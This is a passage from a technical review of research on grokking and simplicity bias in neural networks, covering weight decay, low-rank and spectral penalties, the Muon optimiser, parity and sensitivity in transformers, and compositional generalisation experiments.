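The product in the last column changes little while the weight decay increases twentyfold, as the 1/(ηλ) rule predicts. Doubling the best setting stopped the network from fitting its training pairs.

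Manir and Rupa's transformers, trained with AdamW, needed far more weight decay. None grokked at a weight decay of 0.01. At 0.1 the average delay was about 203,000 steps, and between 0.5 and 5.0 it varied from 24,000 to 65,000 with no clear trend. They call 5.0 the best value because it had the shortest delay with three seeds. But when they repeated it with five seeds, the average was 50,800 steps, the same as with five seeds at 1.0.

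### Low-Rank Decay

The most direct comparison between weight decay and a nuclear norm penalty comes from a preliminary draft by Mingyu Li, *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*. Li trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with scale-invariant query and key matrices that weight decay cannot directly simplify. Li's penalty step is

W ← W − ηλ(‖W‖_F/‖P‖_F)P,

where P is the polar factor of W. The ratio of norms gives the step the same length as a weight decay step with the same λ, so the two methods move a matrix equally far but in different directions.

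With 40 per cent of the pairs used for training, test accuracy passed 95 per cent within 3,000 steps under Low-Rank Decay but stayed below 50 per cent under weight decay. The stable rank of the query and key matrices, which Li calls effective rank, fell from about 35 to about 3 in the first 500 steps under Low-Rank Decay, while it remained near 25 under weight decay. A random 128×128 matrix has a stable rank of roughly 32, so 35 is close to the value before training. In a grid of runs that varied the share of pairs used for training and the penalty strength, Low-Rank Decay also succeeded with fewer training pairs and over a wider range of strengths than weight decay did.

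These are large differences, but Li may have used too little weight decay for a fair comparison. Li tested strengths from 0.0001 to 0.05, and Manir and Rupa's transformers were slow at 0.1 compared with 0.5. The set-ups differ and Li does not give a learning rate, so the ranges may not be directly comparable. Still, a network below 50 per cent after 3,000 steps might only need more time or stronger decay.

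Li applied weight decay to nearly all the weights, including the embeddings and the output layer, but Low-Rank Decay only to the attention and fully connected matrices inside the transformer blocks. Part of Low-Rank Decay's advantage could therefore come from leaving the other weights alone.

Li reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, which matters because the timing of grokking can vary widely between seeds. When Manir and Rupa trained one small network with five seeds, four runs grokked after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not grok within 400,000 steps.

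Li acknowledges that the experiment also does not show that the fall in rank caused the network to generalise. The penalty could have lowered the rank and sped up learning separately. The proposed mechanism applies after memorisation, when the loss gradient has almost vanished, but most of the fall in rank took place in the first 500 steps. If the network was still learning its training pairs then, the mechanism cannot explain that part of the fall.

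### A rank that peaks when the network groks

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (October 2026) favoured low rank in a different way. It replaced the first weight matrix of a fully connected network with a product of two matrices, AB, that could still reach full rank. This made the networks grok 7.2 to 8.4 times sooner on three tasks. The factorisation alone biased the matrix towards low rank, in line with the theorems on products of matrices.

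The effective rank of the product dipped early, rose to its highest value when generalisation began, and fell afterwards. In the transformer that Yunis and colleagues studied, by contrast, effective rank and test error dropped together. A bias towards low rank may still have helped the factorised network, but a sudden drop in rank cannot have started its improvement. Factorising a matrix also changes how fast the network learns different directions, which could explain the speed-up regardless of the final rank.

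### Muon's faster grokking

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold compared Muon with AdamW on several small numerical tasks, mostly modular arithmetic, in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025). On average, Muon reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen examples after 102.89 passes through the training data, compared with 153.09 for AdamW. They attributed the speed-up to several features of Muon, including spectral norm constraints and orthogonalised updates, but did not test these features separately.

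*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) examines two parts of Muon, orthogonalisation (the polar-factor step) and a scaling factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. Wang trained one-layer transformers on 40 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with five seeds for each variant. The table gives the average number of steps until test accuracy first reached 95 per cent, the average number until it stayed at or above that level for the rest of training, and the largest singular value at the moment of grokking.

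| Update rule | First reaches 95% | Stays at 95% or above | Largest singular value | Frequencies in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 5.5 | Spread out |
| Orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 | 6.2 | Spread out |
| Scaling only | 3,088 | 4,932 | 11.0 | Concentrated |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 15.9 | Concentrated |

Orthogonalisation accounts for the whole speed-up in this test. The result does not rule out a role for spectral norm limits, because the scaling factor is a fixed number for each matrix and does not limit the weights' norm.

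The networks trained with Muon were simpler than AdamW's by spectral norm, which was about a third as large, but more complex by the number of frequencies they used. An embedding that uses all 48 frequencies about equally needs about 96 directions, while one that relies on five needs about ten. Muon therefore seems to learn the rule without finding the compact solution that a low-rank penalty should favour. This agrees with the theory that Muon strengthens all singular directions at similar rates.

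The evidence about frequencies is weaker than the evidence about speed. Random embeddings also have spread-out frequencies, so Wang checked whether Muon had left the embeddings close to their random starting values. The embeddings changed by 0.994 times their original size under Muon and 0.996 times under AdamW, and Wang concluded that both had rewritten them. But the change would also be 0.994 if the embeddings had kept their random pattern and shrunk to 0.6 per cent of their original size. Wang also describes the frequency measure as coarse.

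Truong warns that measures of a network's internal structure are still changing when the network groks, so the gap between 5.5 and 15.9 might also change with further training.

The speed-up did not extend to every operation. On modular subtraction, AdamW took 5,850 steps on average to grok, orthogonalisation alone took 6,230 and full Muon took 8,925. One of the five Muon runs failed to grok.

### Speed rankings that reverse

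The usual measure of grokking speed is how soon test accuracy first crosses a threshold such as 95 per cent. Accuracy can later fall back below the threshold, so this measure can favour an unstable method.

Wang reduced Muon's Newton–Schulz iterations from five to one and dropped the scaling factor. The modified optimiser first reached 95 per cent accuracy after 1,395 steps on average, compared with 1,750 for ordinary Muon. But in six of eight runs its accuracy later collapsed, in some cases to between 23 and 38 per cent. It did not stay above 95 per cent until step 3,800, while ordinary Muon stayed above that level once it had reached it.

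The ranking of AdamW and Muon can reverse in the same way. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW first crossed the threshold after 838 steps and Muon after 881, but Muon stayed above it from step 6,631 onwards and AdamW only from step 7,769.

The stability measure depends on how long training continues, because a single late dip can postpone the recorded time by thousands of steps. In a second set of runs at the original learning rate of 0.001, full Muon first crossed the threshold at an average of 1,856 steps, as before, but became stable only at step 4,744. Tveit and colleagues recorded only the first crossing, and Li counted a run as successful once it had passed 95 per cent, so neither result shows how consistently the networks kept up that performance.

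### Limiting the size of activations

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, sped up grokking with a penalty that does not act on the weights' singular values. Let h be the vector of activations that a layer produces for one example, and d its length. They add to the loss a multiple of

(‖h‖ − √d)²/d.

The penalty pulls the length of the activation vector h towards √d, which is about 22.6 for layers of width d = 512. The rationale is that the usual classification loss rewards a network for making its activations ever larger, because larger activations make its predictions more confident. Limiting their length should force the network to change their direction instead. The penalty also restrains the weights indirectly, mostly in input directions that vary a lot across examples.

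The experiments compared the penalty with other regularisers in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 97 from half of the input pairs.

| Method | Epochs until grokking | Reported effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.001 | Did not grok | 135 |
| Dropout | 22,000 | 378 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 15,540 | 402 |
| Activation penalty | 2,460 | 443 |

The fastest method had the highest reported rank, and the network that only memorised had the lowest. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that networks grok by lowering their rank. The frequencies the networks used are also evidence against that idea. Under strong weight decay, the network relied mainly on two or three frequencies, whereas with the activation penalty, small groups of units specialised in each of the 48.

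The rank figures cannot be right as described, because Tiwari and colleagues define effective rank as the stable rank of the activations over a batch of 256 examples, which cannot exceed 256. Even correct values could not be compared directly with Li's figures, which are for weights rather than activations.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. They report grokking at 2,460 epochs in this comparison but at 6,167 in another, apparently with the same penalty. The strongest weight decay they tried was 0.1 with AdamW, a setting at which Manir and Rupa's transformers were still slow to grok. They describe their evidence as correlational because the penalty changed the size and rank of the activations and the sharpness of the loss together.

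### Separating norm from spectral entropy

Regularisation usually changes both the size of the weights and the shape of their spectrum, so it is hard to know which one matters. There is some evidence that size matters. Manir and Rupa trained five networks of width 512 and found that the typical weight was always between 0.016 and 0.025 when the network grokked, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. They interpret this as a threshold that the norm must fall below. But they trained each network only once, and Notsawo and colleagues saw networks generalise while the norm was rising.

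In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that the shape of the spectrum matters more. They measured the activations just before the output layer of a one-layer transformer. They then calculated an entropy from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, as is done for effective rank, and divided it by its maximum. The result is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one.

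This normalised entropy was about 0.78 at the start of training and averaged 0.609 when the network grokked. In a layer of 128 units, that drop is like going from 44 equally active directions to 19. The researchers treat 0.609 as a critical threshold, but the values at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across ten runs, so some networks generalised before their entropy had fallen that far.

They then tried to keep the entropy from falling by replacing each example's activations, at every training step, with a mixture of 90 per cent its own and 10 per cent another example's. This delayed grokking from an average of 14,360 steps to 19,420. In a further 30 runs they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed its usual course, and 28 of these runs grokked, after an average of 22,664 steps. The researchers conclude that falling entropy, rather than the norm, drives generalisation.

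The experiment shows that a normal weight norm is not enough for grokking on the usual schedule, but it is weaker evidence about entropy. If the two mixed examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the covariance matrix by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and leaves the normalised entropy unchanged, so any effect on entropy must come from how the network trains on the mixtures. Mixing also adds irrelevant information to every example, which could slow learning by itself. No group had rescaled weights without mixing, so the rescaling may also have contributed to the longer delay.

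DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, acted on the spectrum of the weights more directly by penalising the entropy of each matrix's singular values, which is the logarithm of its effective rank. Unlike the nuclear norm, this penalty does not reward small weights. It caused grokking and produced networks that were less complex than those trained with weight decay alone, by a measure based on how far the weights could be compressed. This is better evidence that pressure towards low effective rank can help on modular arithmetic, though it does not show that other methods work the same way.

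Falling entropy is not sufficient for generalisation either. When Truong and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the task, the entropy of the activations fell but the networks did not grok. Their activations had hardly any of the wave structure that the rule requires.

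## Tasks where one input symbol can change the answer

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, so changing any single bit changes the answer. Transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings, and several theorems explain this difficulty by a bias in transformers toward functions whose output changes little when one symbol changes. Spectral norm penalties also favour such functions, so one might expect them to make parity even harder to learn, but nobody seems to have published a direct test.

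### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) compares several functions by this measure, including the three in the table.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Value for n = 101 | Strings that no single flip affects |
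|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 101 | None |
| Is the first bit 1? | 1 | 1 | None |
| Majority: are there more 1s than 0s? | About 0.8√n | 8.0 | 84% |

Flipping any one of the n bits changes the parity of a string, while the answer to the first-bit task changes only when the first bit is flipped. A single flip can change the majority only when the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal. With three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0. The other six have sensitivity 2, because flipping either of the two matching bits changes the majority. The average sensitivity over all eight strings is 12/8, or 1.5.

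### Why averaging hides single symbols

If two inputs lie a distance d apart and a network must give them outputs that differ by m, its Lipschitz constant must be at least m/d. If the bits and the answer are written as 0 or 1, flipping one bit moves the input by 1 and must change the parity output by 1, so the constant must be at least 1. A constant of 1 is also enough for any string length, because a function defined on separate points can be extended to the space between them without raising its constant. Parity is therefore as smooth by this measure as the first-bit task, and the bound alone does not make it hard.

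The difficulty comes from averaging. If an attention head gives n symbols equal weight, flipping one of them moves the average by 1/n. To turn this change into an output gap of m, the later layers need a Lipschitz constant of at least mn. Suppose these layers consist of three weight matrices with ReLUs between them, and each matrix has a spectral norm of at most 2. Their combined Lipschitz constant is then at most 8, so the network can keep a gap of 1 only for strings of up to eight bits.

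Majority also needs a steep slope, but only where the average is close to one half. The average of a random string usually differs from one half by about 1/(2√n), so a slope of order √n is enough for most strings. For parity, the output must switch between 0 and 1 each time the number of ones increases by one, so a gentle slope fails everywhere.

The first-bit task requires a head to concentrate on one position. If that position's score exceeds every other score by 5, its attention weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 60 per cent for 100 symbols but only 1.5 per cent for 10,000. Limits on the query and key matrices restrict the size of this gap. Multiplying all scores by log n keeps the weight from vanishing as the string grows. This length-scaled attention avoids the averaging step for functions that depend on a few bits, but it does not help with parity, which depends on all of them.

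After averaging, layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides the results by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the entries are nearly equal, this division magnifies their differences. With ε = 0 the magnification has no limit, so a difference of 1/n can become as large as the task requires, whatever the spectral norms. Hahn and Rofin recount that Chiang and Cholak used this in 2022 to build by hand a transformer that computes parity, but could not find such a solution by training.

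Real networks use a positive ε, and for this case Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that flipping one bit moves the final output by at most a constant divided by n, provided the weights stay within fixed limits. A fixed transformer therefore cannot keep a fixed margin on arbitrarily long strings, even for the first-bit task. But with ε at the common value of 0.00001, two layers of normalisation can multiply the constant by about ten billion, so the bound alone barely restricts what a transformer can do on strings of a few thousand bits.

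### Isolated and sharp solutions

Hahn and Rofin prove that a sensitive function requires large weights, strong magnification by layer normalisation, or both. Let B be the product over all layers of the largest magnification in each, and H the number of attention heads. Then

C × (average of B²) ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where as(f) is the average sensitivity. C depends on the sizes of the weights, including the spectral norms of all the matrices, and grows exponentially with the norms of the query–key products after the first layer. For parity, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. For majority it stays below 1. A penalty that keeps the spectral norms small would keep C small, so a network that computes parity would have to rely more on magnification.

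Strong magnification makes a network fragile because it occurs only where the variance inside a layer is close to zero, and a small change to the weights usually moves the variance away from zero. Suppose the outputs are +1 and −1 and the network is wide compared with its depth. Hahn and Rofin prove that on long enough strings, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by a mean squared amount of at least about as(f)/n. For parity this bound is about 1, the same as if the changed network answered 0 to every string. For majority it approaches zero.

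A transformer that computes parity is isolated, because nearby weight settings give very different functions on long strings. This also explains why a network that has learned parity on short strings fails on longer ones, since any small deviation from the exact solution causes errors once the strings are long enough. The theorem does not establish how long the strings must be, and it describes solutions rather than the course of training.

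The experiments used strings of 4 to 30 bits. As the strings got longer, the sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily, while for the other functions it stayed orders of magnitude lower. During training on 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly, just as sharpness jumped. Weight decay then shrank the weights while the magnification grew, as the inequality predicts. The researchers discarded runs that failed to learn, so these results do not show how often training succeeds.

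They also found that transformers tended towards low sensitivity when the data had no pattern. They assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. Across all the strings, the transformers' answers had a lower average sensitivity than the random answers.

Kövér and colleagues describe the same preference in terms of volume. With ε = 0, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some long strings for which no single flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, so the weight settings that compute it for all lengths have zero volume. The settings that compute the first-bit task also have zero volume, yet their transformers learned that task reliably at moderate lengths, so zero volume alone cannot explain why parity is harder in practice.

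### Depth does not make parity learnable

According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026), a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. In a one-layer transformer, each head outputs ratios of expressions that are linear in the bits, so the final answer depends on a fixed set of polynomial inequalities of limited degree. A theorem by Kane limits the average sensitivity of each inequality to about √n, up to powers of log n. One layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is of this order, but parity's is higher.

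The number of heads also matters if there is only one layer. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that k heads can compute parity on k bits but not on k + 1, so no fixed number of heads is enough for all input lengths.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity for strings of every length, using ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalisation. This does not contradict the theorem by Kövér and colleagues, because the construction accepts the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, and the vectors that mark each symbol's position can grow with the length of the string.

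Training does not reliably find such solutions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on strings of 8 to 256 bits, with up to 65,536 examples. The networks learned majority, but as the strings got longer they could not fit even their training examples for parity, so the problem was optimisation rather than generalisation to new strings. A separate test used training strings of 8 to 32 bits and test strings of up to 256. Majority generalised to the longer strings in at least one configuration, while parity failed with all three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a similar contrast between parity tasks and counting or majority tasks.

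However, low sensitivity does not guarantee that a task is easy. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input. This criterion correctly predicted the results of ordinary training on six of the nine tasks it covers. The other three were low-sensitivity tasks that the transformers failed to learn, such as adding two binary numbers.

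Whether training examples are repeated can also matter. *Sometimes less is more* trained a small transformer for 10,000 steps on parities that depended on different numbers of bits. The transformer reliably learned a 16-bit parity when the same 8,000 examples were reused, but failed above 10 bits when every batch contained new examples.

### Parity as a high-frequency wave

Sensitivity has an exact link to frequency. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Every function of the bits is then a weighted sum of products of bits, and each product is the parity of the bits it includes. For majority on three bits, the sum is

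½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A product of many bits corresponds to a high-frequency wave. For functions with outputs of +1 and −1, average sensitivity equals the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by the number of bits in its product. For majority this gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, as before. Parity on n bits is a single product of all n bits, so it has a very short description but the highest possible frequency.

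*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses this decomposition to bound the error on new data. If a function has ω products of D bits each, the main sharpness term in the bound grows as ωD³. The bound assumes that training finds a solution with weights no larger, and a loss no sharper, than those of a hand-constructed transformer. In the paper's tests, the trained networks' weights were about a hundred times smaller than the constructed transformer's, and their loss was about a hundred times less sharp.

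With 8,192 training examples and D from 1 to 5, the gap between training and test error rose faster than linearly with D, as the bound predicts. Five was the highest value at which training converged. The fully proved version of the bound is so loose that, for ten products of two bits on strings of length 20, it is informative only with about two billion examples. Replacing one term with a measured estimate reduces this number to 8,192.

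### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can avoid the high sensitivity of parity by writing down a running answer after each bit:

t₁ = x₁, then tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ, keeping only the remainder after division by 2.

A transformer can compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s, by writing the running parity after each symbol. For the string 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step depends only on the previous parity and the current symbol, so its sensitivity is at most 2, however long the string. Hahn and Rofin prove that the same method gives bounded sensitivity per step for any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. When they trained transformers to write these steps for parity, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

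Lintilhac and Shaikh find that their upper bound on the error grows linearly with the length of the string if the network writes out the steps, and exponentially if it answers directly. Because these are only upper bounds, the errors themselves may not differ this much. Training on written steps also gives the network a correct answer to learn from after every bit, instead of one per string, so lower sensitivity may not be the only benefit.

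*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of chain-of-thought steps needed to compute parity grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. In hard attention, each head attends to only one position. Fixing a small share of the input bits can therefore make every internal value depend on only a few of the remaining bits. If the transformer writes few steps, fixing some more bits then determines all the steps and the final answer, while many input bits are still free. But parity depends on every bit, so a short sequence of steps cannot be enough.

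Multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected also need a number of steps that grows at least roughly linearly with input length in this model. This bound does not apply to softmax attention, because the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues computes parity without written steps. Trained transformers still behaved much as the bound suggests. On strings of up to 500 bits, they succeeded when the training data included at least about every third running answer, but not when it included fewer.

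### Why modular addition is different

In modular addition, too, raising a by 1 always changes the remainder of a + b. Yet the experiments on grokking showed that networks can compute it with only a few waves. The network learns its embeddings, so it can place the numbers from 0 to 96 around a circle, with 96 next to 0. Adding b then means turning by a fixed angle, which is a smooth operation.

Parity is also a form of modular addition, since it adds n bits modulo 2. Each 1 can be represented as a 180-degree rotation around a circle. The usual modular addition task combines only two numbers, while parity combines n bits. A network that averages the bits first has to recover the exact count from averages that differ by as little as 1/n. Whether a function is simple therefore depends on how the network represents the input and which operations it can use.

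In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues replaced ReLU with an activation function whose shape they optimised for good performance on held-out data. For modular addition, the optimised function looked like a sine wave. Networks that used it learned addition modulo 27 about ten times faster than ReLU networks and hardly showed the delay typical of grokking. Some of them later overfitted, unlike the successful ReLU networks.

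### No direct test of spectral penalties

Nobody seems to have published a test of a spectral penalty on full parity, counting or sorting. The closest work is Tveit and colleagues' comparison of Muon and AdamW, which included parity on ten bits. They trained on half of the 1,024 possible strings, with equivalent weight decay for both optimisers. Muon with weight decay limits the weights' spectral norms, so a result for parity alone would be relevant, but they report only averages over all their tasks. Even if Muon learned parity faster, that would not show that the norm limit helped, because Wang traced Muon's advantage on modular addition to its orthogonalised updates.

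*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) studies sparse parity, which depends on only a few input bits and so has low sensitivity. On this task, the strength of weight decay determined the weight norm at which networks generalised. A fourfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalise about fourfold, but changed that norm by only about 3 per cent. Holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay. This experiment controlled the overall size of the weights, not the shape of their spectrum.

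The case against spectral norm penalties on sensitive tasks is therefore an inference from the theorems. It is strongest for networks that average over long inputs and have little or no layer normalisation, which can undo much of the shrinking. The inference does not extend to every spectral penalty. Counting the 1s in a string requires only one direction, so a preference for low rank need not conflict with parity. But a nuclear norm penalty would still shrink that direction and could weaken the signal from each bit.

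### Data that call for more complex functions

Teney and colleagues also found everyday tasks on which ReLU networks learn functions that are too simple. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. This measure is closer to smoothness than to rank, so it is relevant to penalties that limit the Lipschitz constant.

On four standard image classification tasks, the optimised activation functions brought little benefit. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GELU, which is already in common use. But on a regression task with the same images, where the network had to output the digit's value as a number, optimised activation functions clearly raised accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

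They saw similar gains on 16 tabular data sets, where a small change to one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the correct answer. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data with sharp thresholds, but optimised activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and on some a simple function worked best. These results show that smoother functions are not always better, but they don't measure how much harm a spectral penalty would do, because the researchers changed the activation function and not the weight spectrum.

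### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity can also make a network ignore useful information. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which several features predict the label. In one data set, a single threshold on the first coordinate separates the two classes. Each of the other coordinates needs four thresholds, because the classes alternate along it in five bands. The researchers call the first coordinate simpler because it needs fewer thresholds.

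Shuffling one group of features among the test examples showed whether a trained network used them. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The network had used none of the complex features, although each of them predicted the label perfectly.

In another version, noise limited the simple first coordinate to 95 per cent accuracy, while the banded coordinates still allowed 100 per cent. The networks still relied on the first coordinate alone, so the simplicity bias raised the error on new data from the same source as the training data.

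They found the same pattern with images. Each image combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, and the networks used only the digit. Teney and colleagues ran a similar test with ten classes. Their ReLU network did no better than chance when only the photograph indicated the class, but changing the activation function made the network rely more on the photographs.

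It is unclear whether a spectral norm penalty would make such shortcuts more or less likely. In the data sets by Shah and colleagues, a boundary that uses all the features lies farther from the examples than one that uses only the simplest. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant can therefore reach larger margins with the more complex boundary, so a penalty combined with a loss that rewards margins could favour using more features. However, adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs and also rewards distance from the boundary, did not stop the networks from relying on the simplest feature, and nor did combining the predictions of several networks.

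## Evidence from compositional reasoning and language models

Transformers with small initial weights and strong weight decay are better at combining known rules in new ways, and language models pretrained this way scored higher on most benchmarks. Both settings can lower the rank of the weights, but none of these studies used a spectral penalty. Other researchers changed the spectrum directly by deleting small singular values from trained language models. Deleting them from one well-chosen layer improved the answers to some questions, but deleting them throughout a model badly damaged its recall of facts.

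### Learning four operations or fourteen pairs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers on an arithmetic task built from "anchor functions". The letter a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. Each input is a sequence of nine symbols that contains one pair of neighbouring letters. The transformer must apply both operations to the number just before the pair and ignore the other numbers. For the sequence 23, a, b, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72, the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

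Four letters make 16 ordered pairs, and the training data contained all of them except (c, d) and (d, c). A transformer can fit these data by learning either the four operations or 14 separate facts about pairs, such as "a, b adds 6". Only a transformer that has learned the operations can work out that 23 followed by c, d gives 13.

The researchers trained ten-layer transformers on 900,000 sequences, varying the initial weights and the amount of weight decay. They drew the initial weights at random with a standard deviation of n^(−γ), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The usual choice is γ = 0.5. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, raising γ to 0.8 lowers the standard deviation from 0.032 to 0.004.

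With weight decay fixed at 0.01, transformers with large initial weights did poorly even on new examples of the 14 familiar pairs. Those with medium initial weights did well on the familiar pairs but failed on the unseen ones, and those with small initial weights did well on both. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect to smaller initial weights.

Two further tests suggest that the successful transformers learned the separate operations. In one, Zhang and colleagues blocked information about the second letter inside a trained transformer. The inputs (23, a) and (27, b) both lead to 28 after one operation. Inputs that shared an intermediate result like this produced similar internal outputs in transformers that generalised to unseen pairs, but not in the others.

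In the second test, some pairs had answers that broke the rules. Transformers with small initial weights took longer to fit the data as the number of exceptions grew. Those with large initial weights took about the same time regardless of the number of exceptions, as one would expect if they were memorising every pair.

The transformers that had learned the operations also had a lower stable rank in their first-layer query matrices. This fits the theorems, in which small initial weights and weight decay can both favour low rank. But both also change the size of the weights and the speed of learning. The researchers did not vary rank separately, so low rank could be a by-product of learning a few operations instead of many pairs.

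The same settings helped on more realistic tasks. COGS is a data set of sentences that tests models on new combinations of familiar words and grammar. With 20,000 training examples, transformers were over 99 per cent accurate on familiar patterns under both kinds of setting, but those with small initial weights and strong decay did much better on new ones. In an addition task, the training data left out all sums in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. Transformers with small initial weights or strong decay could generally add these pairs too, while the others made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that favouring rules may weaken a model's ability to memorise, and suggest letting such models look up facts in an external source.

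### When weight decay matters

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) tested whether the timing of weight decay matters. Ali's version of the task has eight letters, each standing for a random rearrangement of 16 numbers. He trained two-layer transformers on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and tested them on the other 19. The table shows average accuracy over three runs of 20,000 steps. Random guessing among the 16 numbers would give 0.06.

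| Steps with weight decay | Strength | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.74 |
| All 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 |

Weight decay for a quarter of training therefore worked as well as weight decay throughout, when it was four times as strong so that the total was the same. Ali also applied this total over 2,000 steps. Accuracy was 0.10 when those steps came at the start of training, 0.85 in the middle and 0.50 at the end.

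A short delay before the decay began greatly improved average accuracy. When the 5,000 steps of decay began at step 0, average accuracy was 0.15. Starting at step 100 raised it to 0.61, though the results varied widely between runs, and starting at step 400 raised it to 0.93.

The results do not support Ali's conclusion that weight decay has no effect in the first quarter of training. Decay from step 400 to step 5,400 worked, and it falls almost entirely within that quarter. It shares 4,600 steps with decay from step 0 to step 5,000, which did not work. Either strong decay in the first 400 steps does harm, or the decay after step 5,000 is decisive. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

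The strength of the decay is also uncertain. Under the paper's update rule, each step with decay shrinks the weights by 0.003 × 0.004 of their size, or only about 6 per cent over 5,000 steps. Such a small change seems unlikely to have determined what the transformer learned, so the code may have applied stronger decay than the paper describes.

Ali explains the importance of timing with a simplified model that has one matrix for each memorised pair and a product of two matrices for the rule. The gradient for each matrix in the product is proportional to the other matrix, so the product grows slowly when both start small. Halving the initial weights makes learning the rule about four times slower but does not slow memorising. Weight decay helps most after the model has memorised the pairs but before it has learned the rule, because it then shrinks the memorised answers and leaves an error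 that the rule can correct. The simplified model predicts that decay applied too late does nothing, but in the experiment, decay during the last quarter of training still raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.74.

Very small initial weights made success less likely. Ali multiplied the usual standard deviation of the initial weights, 1/√n, by different factors and trained 12 transformers with each. With a factor of 1.1, all 12 exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, and the average accuracy was 97 per cent. With a factor of 0.5, only eight did, and the average was 64 per cent.

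This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose successful setting of γ = 0.8 corresponds to a factor of only 0.29 for a layer with 64 inputs. Training length may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained for about 92,000 steps, and Ali's model predicts that small initial weights need more time.

The timing effect depends on the task and the network. In four-layer transformers, decay throughout training gave an accuracy of 0.15, while decay in the middle of training gave about 0.50. On modular addition, constant decay was better, and networks grokked after about 700 steps instead of 3,500. Ali also tried a test from SCAN, a set of simple commands, in which the transformer sees "jump" alone during training and must then follow commands such as "jump twice". It produced no completely correct answers under any schedule. Zhang and colleagues saw benefits on SCAN, but they held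 out "turn left" instead and used a larger network.

Ali's measurements of the spectrum show that lower rank was not always better. A fifth of the way through training, Ali calculated (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) for the value matrices. This is the participation ratio of the singular values rather than of their squares, and it can be at most 64 here. A random matrix of this size has a value of about 46. The table gives averages over eight runs with constant weight decay.

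| Weight decay | Participation ratio | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 0.11 |

The best transformers had spectra of intermediate evenness. A penalty that kept lowering the rank might therefore help a transformer at first and then prevent it from learning the rule.

### Pretraining with smaller weights

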